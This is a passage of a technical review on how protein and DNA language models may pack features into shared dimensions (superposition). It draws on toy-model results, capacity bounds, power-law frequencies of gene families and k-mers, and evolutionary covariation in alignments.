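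Features stored in opposite directions interfere only when both are active, and a position never holds two letters at once. A layer can store A and C as opposite directions in one dimension, and G and T in another. If the letter is A, the readings for A, C, G and T are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and a ReLU sets the −1 to 0. Two dimensions are therefore enough to store all four nucleotides without error, even though A and T each have a density above 0.21.

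The same holds for helix and strand. A residue can be in a helix, a strand or neither, but not both, so a single dimension can hold +1 for helix, −1 for strand and 0 for neither. Under the threshold, helix would get its own dimension, but sharing that dimension with strand loses no information.

The limit of 0.21 also applies only to on/off features. A property such as hydrophobicity, which measures how strongly a residue avoids water, has some value at every residue. Its density is 1, so its kurtosis depends only on how the values are distributed. The kurtosis is 1.8 if the values are spread evenly over a range and 3 if they are normally distributed, and sharing a dimension has no advantage in either case.

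### How many features are active together

Interference at a position depends on *k*, the number of features active there, whereas density describes a single feature. If a model represents *n* features, the average *k* is the sum of their densities.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover all *n* features. The readout projects the activations onto one probe vector per feature. Each result must be within a fixed error *ε* of the feature's true value whenever at most *k* features are active, with values between −1 and 1. A width proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough, and no design can use much less, because the required width is at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*).

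The *k*² term comes from the worst case, in which all *k* active features push a reading in the same direction. Each must then overlap the probe by less than about *ε*/*k* to keep the total below *ε*. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the width, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times as many dimensions. The factor log *n* appears because the limit must hold even for the largest of many random overlaps, which is larger than a typical one.

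To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues had to rule out designs in which a feature's probe points in a different direction from the feature. They used the matrix of overlaps between all probes and all features, whose rank cannot exceed the layer's width. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entry off the diagonal. They applied this theorem to every sufficiently large block of the matrix and proved that if the layer is too narrow, some probe overlaps with at least 2*k* other features by more than *ε*/*k*. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating those *k* features together makes the error larger than *ε*.

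The lower bound also holds when features are on/off and the readout only has to classify each one as present or absent. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help, because neither can reverse the order of two readings. A decoder that searches for a sparse combination of features that matches the activations can work with a smaller width, about *k* log(*n*/*k*).

A linear readout that may fail occasionally also needs less width. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considered a fixed set of *k* active features and random feature directions. Without noise, a linear readout recovers all *n* values to within *ε*, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, if the width is at least

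(2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*)

This width grows only in proportion to *k*, because random overlaps have different signs and partly cancel. With 10,000 features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows 11 active features at a width of 1,280 and 70 at a width of 8,192. Garg and colleagues' proof uses a random construction that must work for every combination of active features, and with the same settings it allows only 2 and 6 (own calculation). These numbers are all guaranteed minimums, so a trained layer might represent more active features.

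For a language model, the result that grows in proportion to *k* is probably more relevant, because training minimises the average loss and a combination of features that almost never occurs adds little to it. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy can behave differently from the uniform accuracy in Garg and colleagues' bound. The width that Guo and colleagues derived for the toy model, *np* log(1/*p*), is also proportional to the average number of active features, *np*. However, Vompa's result assumes that the directions are independent of which features are active. If the same features regularly occur together, their overlaps matter more than those of other pairs.

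### Estimating the number for a residue

The sum of the known densities is a rough minimum for *k* at a residue. Every residue has exactly one letter, which contributes 1. Helix and strand together add about 0.5, and lying in a known domain adds about 0.55. The other features in the protein table add 0.05, so the total is about 2.

A model probably uses many more features than these. It needs information about the surrounding letters to predict a hidden one, and a vector that recorded the letters at ten positions on either side would have 20 more active features. The total would be about 22, twice the number that Vompa's formula allows at a width of 1,280. Annotations therefore cannot show whether a residue has few enough active features for a linear readout to recover them all.

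The experimenter largely determines the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder by choosing the cap on active latents or the penalty for them, so this number does not directly measure *k*. If the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents at every position, the count is the same for a residue in an active site as for one in a loose tail of the chain.

Latents also don't have to match features one to one. Simon and Zou found a cluster of latents for the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three of these latents were most active at slightly different places in the site. They could be three features of the model or fragments of one, and how we count them affects both *k* and the densities. A sparse autoencoder can also miss features. Vompa points out that a standard one reads features in a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity,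 whereas a transformer could decode them over several steps. The count would then leave out features that need several steps.

### Which features should share dimensions

Active sites, binding sites, disulfide bonds, zinc fingers, promoters and splice sites should share dimensions if they matter enough for the model to represent them. Their densities are so low that even a tenfold undercount would leave them below 0.21. They can also share dimensions when they differ widely in importance. By the formula of Scherlis and colleagues, the largest importance weight at which a feature still shares is about 570 times the smallest for features as rare as active sites, about 11 times for transmembrane segments, and about 4 times for a letter as common as leucine. Common amino acids and transmembrane segments should therefore share only with features of similar importance.

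Features active on a large share of tokens should get dimensions to themselves. Examples are "this letter lies in a transposable element", "this protein is bacterial" and, in a bacterial genome, "this letter is coding on the strand the model reads". In proteins, helix and strand should share one dimension, while the four nucleotides at a DNA position should take up two or three. Even a few dozen such features would use only a small part of a layer with 1,280 dimensions.

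The rest of the layer holds more features than dimensions only if enough rare features are useful. Suppose ten features are active at an average residue, which is within the limit from Vompa's formula at this width. If the average density across all features is 0.01, the model has 10/0.01 = 1,000 features and can give each its own dimension, since it has 1,280 dimensions. If the average density is 0.001, it has 10,000 features, or about eight per dimension. Features outnumber dimensions when the average density is below 10/1,280, or about 0.008, which is far below the kurtosis threshold. Active sites and disulfide bonds are rarer than this, but superposition requires thousands of useful features that are about as rare.

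## How unevenly families, domains and k-mers occur

Two collections of features can have the same average density but very different distributions of frequency. In the example of 10,000 features with an average density of 0.001, all of them could be about equally rare, or a few dozen could be active at many residues while thousands almost never are. In the second case, a layer of width 1,280 could give each common feature its own dimension and drop the rest with little added error. The gain from superposition therefore depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest.

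A power law is the usual description of such a fall. If we rank the features from most to least common, the density of the feature at rank *i* is

*p*ᵢ ∝ *i*^(−*α*)

where *α* is the rank exponent. At *α* = 0 all features are equally common. At *α* = 1, which is Zipf's law for the words in a text, the tenth feature is a tenth as common as the first, and at *α* = 2 it is a hundredth as common.

### A toy model with power-law frequencies

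*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses frequencies of this kind for the features in Elhage and colleagues' copying model. In most of its experiments the frequencies add up to 1, so each input has one active feature on average. The squared error weights every feature equally, so one feature matters more than another only because it occurs more often.

Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, and with a reversed version that pushes each feature's vector toward length 1. With enough decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With little or reversed decay, it stored nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition. This control worked at all the rank exponents they tested, from 0 to 2, so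 uneven frequencies did not by themselves prevent superposition.

The earlier comparison of two independent features in one dimension shows why. If the common feature has density *p*₁ and the rare one *p*₂, the loss is *p*₂/3 when the rare one is dropped and *p*₁*p*₂/3 when the two are stored in opposite directions (own calculation). Both losses are proportional to *p*₂, so storing the rare feature lowers the loss however rare it is. But the reduction, *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)/3, shrinks with *p*₂, and a small weight-decay penalty can outweigh it.

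Under weak superposition, almost all of the loss comes from the features the model drops, and this loss is proportional to their total frequency. When *α* is above 1, that total falls with width *m* as *m*^(−(*α*−1)). At *α* = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When a layer of width *m* stores many more than *m* features, the squared overlap between two feature directions is typically about 1/*m*, and the loss falls at the same rate. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They fitted the loss as a power of 1/*m* and got exponents of 1.01 for feature frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law with *α* = 1.2, and 0.89 for a linear decline. At equal width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

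For steep power laws, the exponent rises to about 2(*α* − 1). Only about *m*²/2 directions can keep all their overlaps as small as 1/√*m*. The exponential number mentioned earlier applies to a fixed tolerance, whereas this tolerance shrinks as the layer widens. Any further features overlap more, and their total frequency falls as *m*^(−2(*α*−1)). In the experiments, the exponent was close to 1 for *α* up to 1.5 and close to 2(*α* − 1) above that. Liu and colleagues offer this rule as an observation, since they did not solve the model.

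Crowding should not affect 10,000 features in a layer of width *m* = 1,280, because *m*²/2 is about 819,000. When Liu and colleagues trained networks with *m*²/2 larger than the number of features, the exponent stayed near 1 for *α* below 1.5. For larger *α*, it rose a little but remained below 2(*α* − 1).

The reversed weight decay is artificial, so these experiments are better evidence of how much superposition helps than of when it will occur. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the output layers of language models, which reach it without reversed weight decay.

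### Ten thousand features in 1,280 dimensions

If a layer of width 1,280 stores only the 1,280 most common features, without overlap, its loss comes from occurrences of the other features. Their share of all occurrences is therefore the largest share that packing in more features could recover. The table gives this share for 10,000 equally important features, and the number of features that account for 99% of occurrences (own calculation).

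| Rank exponent *α* | Share of occurrences beyond the top 1,280 | Features that make up 99% of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9,800 |
| 1 | 21% | 9,070 |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 60 |

At *α* = 1, a layer that stores only the top 1,280 features misses about 20% of all occurrences. At *α* = 2, it misses only about 0.04%, so packing more features into the layer would add almost nothing. With a longer list of 100,000 features, the share missed rises to 36% at *α* = 1 but stays below 0.05% at *α* = 2.

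### Training time

Superposition can also change how fast a network learns rare features. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to imitate a teacher that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed weight. The feature at rank *i* had a frequency proportional to *i*^(−*a*) and a weight of *i*^(−*b*), so rarer features could also be less important. One student had a dimension for every feature. Others received the features along fixed random directions in a narrower layer, such as one of width 128, 256 or 512.

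The full-width student learned the features in order, from most to least common. Its loss fell with training time *t* as *t*^(−(*a*+2*b*−1)/*a*). For *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0 the exponent is 0.09, so ten times as much training lowers the loss by less than a fifth. The narrower students had an exponent of about 1 for every *a* and *b* that Chen and colleagues tried, so ten times as much training cut the reducible part of the loss to about a tenth. The random directions mix common and rare features, and the narrower students learned all the features at similar rates.

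This advantage is largest for flat frequency distributions. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the full-width student already has an exponent of 0.5 by the same formula. The advantage is also temporary, because a narrow student's loss eventually stops falling, while the full-width student can keep improving.

Only the narrow students had a ReLU and a bias, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with both. It stayed near 1 when they let training adjust the directions. Because they imposed the narrow layer, their result concerns the speed of learning under superposition and does not show whether a network with a layer wider than it needs would develop superposition.

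### Gene families and domains

Biologists usually report a different exponent. They count the families with *s* members and find that this number falls as *s*^(−*γ*), where *γ* is the size exponent. To convert it, count the families with at least *s* members. That number is proportional to *s*^(−(*γ*−1)), and it is also the rank of a family of size *s*. Solving for *s* gives

*α* = 1/(*γ* − 1)

for *γ* above 1. A size exponent of 1.5 corresponds to a rank exponent of 2, a size exponent of 2 to 1, and a size exponent of 3 to ½. A steep size distribution therefore means a flat rank curve, because very large families are then scarce.

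Huynen and van Nimwegen, in *The frequency distribution of gene family sizes in complete genomes*, found power laws in eleven genomes, including those of six bacteria, yeast and two viruses. *Protein family and fold occurrence in genomes* (2001) reports the same for protein families and folds in the first 20 completely sequenced genomes, with steeper size distributions in smaller genomes. But we can infer little about packing from a power law alone. *Gene family evolution* gives 1 to 3 as the typical range of size exponents in genomics, which corresponds to any rank exponent from ½ upward. That range covers most of the table above, with shares from 65% to below 0.04%.

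Domains appear to be at the steep end of the range. *Universal features in the genome-level evolution of protein domains* covers 327 bacterial genomes and gives size exponents typically between 1 and 2, which imply rank exponents above 1. The most common domain class in *E. coli*, which binds and splits energy-carrying molecules such as ATP, occurs 222 times.

The converted exponent seems to overstate the inequality. Under a pure power law with *α* = 2, the largest class would contain about 61% of all domains. With *α* = 1 and 1,000 classes, it would contain 13%. The largest class in *E. coli* has 222 occurrences, which is only about 5% of the total if the organism's roughly 4,300 proteins have one domain each on average (own calculation). The fitted exponent mostly describes the many small classes, and the largest classes in a finite genome are smaller than the power law implies.

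A protein model also trains on many genomes, and counts within one genome can be a poor guide to the whole collection, because a fold that occurs in many genomes need not have many copies in each. *Fold usage on genomes and protein fold evolution* (2005) reports that the number of copies of a fold within a genome follows a power law, while the number of genomes that contain the fold follows a more complicated distribution.

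Whole databases are closer to a model's training data. *Scaling Law in Sizes of Protein Sequence Families* (Unger, Uliel and Havlin) reports that family sizes in three databases follow power laws with similar exponents. The databases contained a few very large families and many "orphan" proteins with no known relatives. A separate feature for each orphan would help predict only that protein, so there are fewer useful family features than families.

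### K-mers and repeats

Sorting proteins into families requires a decision about which ones are related. Counting k-mers, strings of *k* consecutive letters, does not. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating DNA words and their distributions across the tree of life*, counted them in more than 225,000 genome assemblies. Mantegna and colleagues had compared DNA with human language in 1994 by applying Zipf's law to k-mers, and later researchers disputed the fit. Koilakos and colleagues also found that Zipf's law fits poorly. A modified form, the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, fits much better:

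*f*(*r*) = *C*/(*r* + *β*)^*α*

Here *f*(*r*) is the frequency of the k-mer at rank *r*, and the shift *β* flattens the top of the curve. The fitted exponents are mostly between 2 and 10. Under a plain power law, packing would have no benefit at exponents that large, but the fitted shifts are large too. There are 8,192 distinct k-mers of length 7, counting a k-mer and its counterpart on the other strand as one. With an exponent of 3 and an illustrative shift of 5,000, the most common is only 18 times as frequent as the rarest, and the k-mers beyond the top 1,280 make up 57% of occurrences (own calculation). An exponent from such a fit therefore cannot be used directly in the toy model.

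The fit score is also less informative than it looks, because Koilakos and colleagues computed it on the frequencies themselves, which gives the most common k-mers the most weight. The rare k-mers hardly affect the score, even though they determine how much could be gained by packing.

Some of the unevenness comes from letter frequencies alone, without any biological features. In a random sequence with the human genome's letter frequencies, a k-mer of six As and Ts is about nine times as common as one of six Gs and Cs (own calculation). When Koilakos and colleagues shuffled the letters of real genomes, the rank curves for k-mers of length 3 to 7 kept much of their shape. A model can capture this part of the distribution by representing the local share of G and C, without a feature for each k-mer.

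Longer k-mers reveal more about shared ancestry. In *E. coli*, nearly every k-mer of length 15 occurs only once, so most are too rare to be useful features. The human genome has many exceptions. *Evolutionary dynamics of selfish DNA explains the abundance distribution of genomic subsequences* (Sheinman, Ramisch and colleagues, 2016) reports long k-mers that occur more than 10,000 times, although each would occur only once in a shuffled genome. Most come from transposable elements, such as the Alu family, which has over a million copies of about 300 letters each.

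Sheinman and colleagues attribute the distribution to copying and mutation. Each time a repeat copies itself, all its k-mers gain a copy, and mutations then turn some of these copies into different k-mers. Longer k-mers lose copies faster because they contain more letters that can mutate. In the Alu family, the size exponent starts near 2 for short k-mers and rises with length, as the model predicts. The rank exponent is therefore about 1 for short k-mers and lower for longer ones.

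Counting k-mers can greatly exaggerate the number of features. A 300-letter repeat contains 281 overlapping k-mers of length 20, which tend to occur together. A model could represent them all with one feature for the repeat and another for the position within it.

### How databases reshape the counts

The frequencies in a database also reflect which organisms people have sequenced. If a database had 10,000 genomes of one well-studied bacterium and one genome from each of 10,000 other species, a gene family found only in the bacterium, with one copy per genome, would have 10,000 entries. That is as many as a family found only in the other species, with one copy in each. Both families would appear equally often in the training data if a model were trained on the raw entries.

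Clustering makes a family's weight in training depend on its diversity as well as its size. ESM-2's training used clusters of sequences with about 50% identity, meaning that about half or more of their aligned residues match. The 10,000 near-copies from one bacterium would fall into a single cluster. The other family could occupy thousands of clusters if its members had diverged enough, but only a few if they had changed little. Hen lysozyme and α-lactalbumin, for example, belong to the same family but match at fewer than half of their positions, so they can fall into different clusters.

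How clustering affects the rank exponent depends on how the number of clusters grows with family size (own calculation). If the two are proportional, the exponent stays the same. If large families are more redundant, so that the number of clusters grows only as the square root of family size, the exponent halves. An exponent of 2 in the raw data would then become 1 in training, and the share of occurrences beyond the top 1,280 features would rise from 0.04% to 21%. Which case applies to ESM-2 cannot be determined from the counts within single genomes or those of Unger and colleagues, because neither set comes from its clustered training data.

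### Frequency and importance

The calculations so far assume that every occurrence of a feature is equally useful for prediction, but the model of Chen and colleagues can relax this assumption. Leaving out the feature at rank *i* increases the loss in proportion to the feature's frequency times the square of its weight, or *i*^(−(*a*+2*b*)), so *a* + 2*b* replaces *α* in the table above. With *a* = 1 and *b* = ¼, the effective exponent is 1.5, and the share that packing could save falls from 21% to 1.4%. If rarer features are more useful each time they occur, *b* is negative, and at *b* = −¼ the share rises from 21% to 65% (own calculation).

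Equally common repeats can differ greatly in how much they help a model predict DNA. Specifying one of four equally likely letters takes 2 bits. If a model recognises a repeat and has learned its original sequence, it saves about 1.4 bits per letter when 10% of the letters in a typical copy have changed, but only about 0.2 bits when half have changed (own calculation). Sheinman and colleagues' estimate of the age of the Alu family implies that mutations have changed at most about 9% of the letters in its copies, except at sites where C precedes G, where the share is higher. Recognising Alu should therefore be very useful for predicting human DNA, although a much older repeat that is just as common might hardly help.

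Sheinman and colleagues argue that a subsequence can be abundant because it copies itself well, even if it does nothing for the organism. *Reconsidering the significance of genomic word frequencies* also cautions against inferring function from k-mer counts, because random copying alone could produce the observed distribution. But the training loss does not depend on function, so a useless repeat can still be an important feature. Evo 2's loss puts less weight on repetitive DNA, which would reduce the saving of 1.4 bits per letter to an effective 0.14.

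### How much packing to expect

For protein families and domains, an effective exponent near 1 is a reasonable guess. Fits within bacterial genomes give higher values, but they overstate the size of the largest classes, and clustering may flatten the curve further. With 10,000 equally important features and an exponent of 1, the share of occurrences that would be lost without superposition is 35% at width 320, 21% at 1,280 and 14% at 2,560 (own calculation). The smallest ESM-2 model should therefore gain the most from superposition. Within each model, the directions of common families should overlap less than those of rare ones, as in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues.

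If the effective exponent is 1.5 or more, these shares fall to 3.5% or less. Training could still produce superposition, but superposition would barely lower the loss, and modest weight decay might remove it.

For DNA, the rank curves of short k-mers are flat enough to favor packing if the k-mers are useful as separate features. The 6.5-billion-parameter Evo 2 has a width of 4,096, so it could give each of the 4,096 possible six-letter k-mers its own dimension. To represent each of the 16,384 possible seven-letter k-mers as a separate feature, it would have to pack them into shared dimensions. Among repeats, the most common families should have nearly separate directions if they are useful enough to represent, while rarer families should share dimensions. The reduced loss weight on repeats makes the model more likely to drop the rarest ones.

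## Evolutionary covariation and correlated features

The calculations so far treat features as independent, except for a few that exclude each other, such as the four nucleotides at a position. But many features of proteins are strongly correlated. A residue in a lysozyme is also in a protein with the lysozyme fold, and in the lysozyme family a cysteine at position 6 makes a cysteine at position 127 far more likely. Correlated features interfere more often, so giving them overlapping directions causes more error. But they also carry some of the same information, so a network can store them in fewer dimensions, sometimes without a nonlinear readout.

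### How toy networks arrange correlated features

Elhage and colleagues made correlated features by letting one random draw decide whether all the features in a set were zero. When a set was active, its features still took independent values. They also made sets in which at most one feature could be active at a time. They trained small networks on these features, mostly with two dimensions so they could plot the features' directions.

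Correlated features were represented at right angles when the layer had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, their directions lay as close together as possible, so that each feature raised the other's measured value rather than lowering it. With fewer still, two features *a* and *b* merged into their first principal component, (*a* + *b*)/√2, which kept their sum but lost their difference. Mutually exclusive features tended to have overlapping directions, especially opposite ones.

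Whether correlated features merge also depends on their density. Elhage and colleagues stored six features in two dimensions, grouped into three pairs whose members were always active together. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As density rose, the members of each pair merged, and at high density the result was the same as principal component analysis. Rare features did not merge even though the co-activation within each pair was 1, well above the earlier limit of 4/7. That limit compares arrangements in a single dimension, where two directions can only be identical or opposite.

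Larger networks combined both patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained one with two sets of correlated features. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the layer held more features than it had dimensions. In another experiment, with two sets of three features in three dimensions, the six feature directions often formed the corners of an octahedron. The three directions in each set were perpendicular, and each was opposite a direction from the other set.

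The octahedron works well when the two sets are rarely active together. If only the first set is active, its three features are recovered correctly, and the readings for the second set are zero or negative, so a ReLU removes them. A layer could use this arrangement to store six features, three from each of two protein families, in three dimensions with almost no error, because one stretch of a protein normally belongs to only one family.

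### When interference helps

In the examples so far, interference is an error that the network has to remove. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that interference between correlated features can be part of the correct reading. The toy model's readout for feature *i* is

*x′*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

where the sum over the other features is the interference. If those features are usually active when *i* is, the first term can be smaller than *x*ᵢ, and the interference makes up the difference.

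If we simplify the lysozyme family to only lysozymes and α-lactalbumins, three features describe membership: "belongs to the family", "is a lysozyme" and "is an α-lactalbumin". The first is always the sum of the other two, so a linear readout can recover all three from two dimensions without error. In one solution, each feature's direction has a squared length of ⅔. The family direction has a dot product of ⅓ with each of the other two, which have a dot product of −⅓ with each other (own calculation). For a lysozyme, the readout gives ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 for "family", ⅓ + ⅔ = 1 for "lysozyme" and ⅓ − ⅓ = 0 for "α-lactalbumin".

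The earlier limit for linear readouts, an error of at least *n* − *m* variances, applied to uncorrelated features. For correlated features, the minimum error is the variance outside the *m* leading principal components. If a few directions hold most of the variance, this error can be small even with many more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues call it linear superposition when features are stored in overlapping directions but a linear decoder can still recover them. Packing can therefore exceed 1 simply because some features are redundant, as in the lysozyme family example.

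To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' model on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words after they removed common function words. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The true features were therefore known, and their correlations came from real text.

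At a width of 200, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months often occur in the same passage. In a network of width 1,000, a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the month features, although no two months had perpendicular directions.

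The same network can use helpful interference and also remove harmful interference with a ReLU. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the names of the band's members and other related words raised the output for "Beatles", and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word. When related words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false output.

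Prieto and colleagues then tested how many words a linear decoder could recover from a network of width 800, counting a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words met this threshold and were in linear superposition. Another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. Together they give a packing of about 5.7 words per dimension, of which the linearly recoverable words contribute about 0.65 (own calculation). Most of the packing in this network therefore depended on the ReLU. But the threshold is lenient, and a stricter one would lower both numbers.

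### Tight layers and weight decay

Weight decay penalizes the total squared length of the directions, ‖*W*‖². If the network stores *d* features separately and filters out the interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1, so ‖*W*‖² is about *d*. If it projects the data onto the *m* leading principal components, ‖*W*‖² equals *m*. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, ‖*W*‖² is about 10,000 for separate storage and 200 for the projection. A narrow layer and weight decay therefore both favor solutions that use correlations, provided the covariance is close enough to low-rank for their error to be small.

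In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weight decay reduced superposition among independent features. It can have a different effect on correlated features because it favors shared directions over separate ones. The measure *D*\* = *m*/‖*W*‖² does not detect this sharing. For a projection onto principal components, it equals 1, the value for a layer without superposition, even if thousands of features have overlapping directions.

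Prieto and colleagues trained networks with and without a ReLU, at different widths, on 12 artificial features. They arranged the features in a cycle, like the months, so that neighbors were often active together. The linear networks always projected the features onto the leading principal components, which preserved the cycle. The ReLU networks did the same at widths below 6. At widths from 6 to 10 they stored the features as opposite pairs, and at a width of 12 each feature had its own dimension. Twelve features form six opposite pairs, which would explain why the change came at a width of 6.

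In the text networks, different groups of words changed arrangement at different layer widths. As the layer widened, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while those for the Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. If protein models behave similarly, correlated features of some protein families should still share directions at widths where those of other families have separate ones.

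Clusters alone are weak evidence that a network has stored the features in them accurately. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, words formed meaningful clusters even when the networks recovered less than 30% of their variance. An ordered arrangement can also occur without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using uncorrelated combinations of cities. The network represented the cities' coordinates, so the cities formed a map. A protein model could likewise arrange amino acids by hydrophobicity because it uses that quantity, whether or not the amino acids occur together.

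### Two kinds of biological correlation

Evolution produces two kinds of correlation that are easy to confuse. One is between letters in different columns of an alignment of proteins from a single family.

The other kind of correlation is between features that occur together because members of a protein family share them. The lysozyme fold, secretion from the cell and four disulfide bridges occur together in hen lysozyme. Across a database of thousands of families, such features are strongly correlated even if no two columns of the lysozyme alignment covary. If every lysozyme had the same sequence, the alignment columns would not vary, but "has the lysozyme fold" and "is secreted" would still occur together at every lysozyme residue.

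The toy models' limits on co-activation apply directly to correlations between features, whereas alignment covariance describes correlations between the letters from which a model might compute features. Alignment covariance is relevant to superposition only if a model has to compress the differences between members of one family, and the result depends on which differences the model keeps.

Whole genes are also correlated with each other. *Defining hierarchical protein interaction networks from spectral analysis of bacterial proteomes* counts how often each of 10,177 groups of corresponding genes occurs in 7,047 bacterial proteomes (the full sets of proteins of the organisms). The variance of the principal components of these counts falls roughly as a power law, and the leading components reflect the organisms' ancestry. A protein model takes one protein at a time as input, without the organism's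 other genes. A DNA model such as Evo 2 can take many genes in one window, so it could represent a common feature such as "this genome is from a relative of *E. coli*" and use it to predict much of the sequence.

### Direct and indirect covariation

To measure covariation in an alignment, biologists count how often amino acid *a* occurs in column *i* while amino acid *b* occurs in column *j*. They then subtract the frequency expected if the columns were independent:

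*C*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *b*) = *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *b*) − *f*ᵢ(*a*)*f*ⱼ(*b*)

Each column has 21 frequencies, one for each of the 20 amino acids and one for gaps. These add up to 1, so a family with *L* columns has 20*L* independent variables. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix give the variance along its principal directions, or modes.

Two columns can covary even if their residues never touch. If residue *i* touches *j* and *j* touches *k*, changes at *i* and *k* can be correlated through *j*. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue coevolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011) describes separating direct from indirect correlations as crucial for finding contacts. Direct coupling analysis fits a probability model with a coupling for each pair of columns, and its strongest couplings predict contacts. In a fast approximate version, the couplings are the negative inverse of the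 covariance matrix. Inversion turns small eigenvalues into large ones, so modes with low variance can produce strong couplings.

A pair of cysteines that form a disulfide bridge shows why. Suppose the presence of a cysteine at each position is a variable scaled to variance 1, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.9. Their normalised sum then has variance 1.9, and their normalised difference has variance 0.1 (own calculation). The low variance of the difference reflects the constraint linking the two positions, since losing only one cysteine would break the bridge.

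Cocco, Monasson and Weigt (2012), in *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins*, found such modes in a family of small proteins that block the digestive enzyme trypsin. The alignment has 53 columns and therefore 1,060 modes. After they rescaled the covariance so that the average eigenvalue was 1, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 23. Of the four modes with the smallest eigenvalues, three each marked a different disulfide bond, with large entries of opposite sign at the two cysteines, and the fourth combined two of those bonds. In a family of bacterial signalling proteins, the most concentrated low-variance mode linked a negatively charged amino acid with a positively charged one.

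The largest modes spread over much more of the protein. In the trypsin inhibitors, the first mode had its largest entries at conserved positions. The second and third marked gaps at the two ends of the alignment, which arise partly from how alignment software works. To avoid zeros, Cocco and colleagues had added artificial counts with about the same total weight as the real sequences. Adding these counts is equivalent to mixing the family with random sequences, so the first mode partly separates family members from random ones. Even a perfectly conserved family would have a large first eigenvalue with these counts, so that eigenvalue is a poor measure of ancestry.

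### Shared ancestry and groups of residues

Shared ancestry can produce large modes without any interaction between residues. Suppose a family has two main branches, and the ancestor of one branch acquired new letters at positions 10 and 50, which don't interact. Many of its descendants inherit both letters, so the two columns covary. Ancestry can do this at many positions at once, concentrating a lot of variance in a few modes.

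According to Qin and Colwell's *Power law tails in phylogenetic systems* (2018), ancestry gives the large eigenvalues a power-law distribution. They found this distribution throughout the large alignments used for contact prediction, and they argue that it depends on sequence length and average branch length but hardly on the shape of the family tree. Removing the modes with the largest eigenvalues improved contact prediction.

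Rodriguez Horta and Weigt (2021), in *On the effect of phylogenetic correlations in coevolution-based contact prediction in proteins*, tested the role of ancestry by randomising alignments from 60 protein families. In one version they shuffled each column separately, which kept the letter frequencies but removed all other patterns. In another they swapped letters within columns until the distances between sequences closely matched the originals, which kept conservation and most information about ancestry but removed links due to protein structure or function. Unlike the simple shuffle, this version reproduced the long tail of large eigenvalues almost exactly.

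In direct coupling analysis of the same alignments, however, the largest couplings from the natural sequences were much larger than those from either randomised version, and nearly all of them were between residues in contact. Shared ancestry therefore explains most of the leading eigenvalues but not the strongest couplings. *A multi-scale coevolutionary approach to predict interactions between protein domains* describes the signals from ancestry and contacts as lying in opposite tails of the spectrum.

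Large modes can also contain information about function. In *Protein Sectors*, Halabi, Rivoire and colleagues (2009) studied an alignment of 1,470 serine proteases, a family of mostly protein-cutting enzymes, across 223 positions. They used a covariance matrix that gives conserved positions more weight, and found only five modes that stood out from random data. They removed the first mode, which they attributed to ancestry. The remaining signal covered 65 positions in three groups, which they called sectors.

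The residues in each sector are connected in the folded protein. One sector surrounds the pocket that recognises the target, another runs through the protein's core, and the third contains the residues that cut the target. When Halabi and colleagues mutated residues in the first sector, the enzyme's activity changed but its heat stability hardly did. Mutations in the core sector mainly affected heat stability. A model that kept only the leading modes of such a matrix could therefore retain distinctions that matter for function as well as ancestry.

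Contacts and sectors may not be fully separate. *Elements of Coevolution in Biological Sequences* (Rivoire, 2012) connects them through groups of intermediate size called "sectons". In the simulated sequences of *Impact of phylogeny on the inference of functional sectors*, selection on a sector produces an outlying eigenvalue in a matrix based on the inverse covariance. Shared ancestry makes this eigenvalue less distinct but does not remove it. Some functional groups could therefore also leave a signal in low-variance directions.

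### What compression would lose

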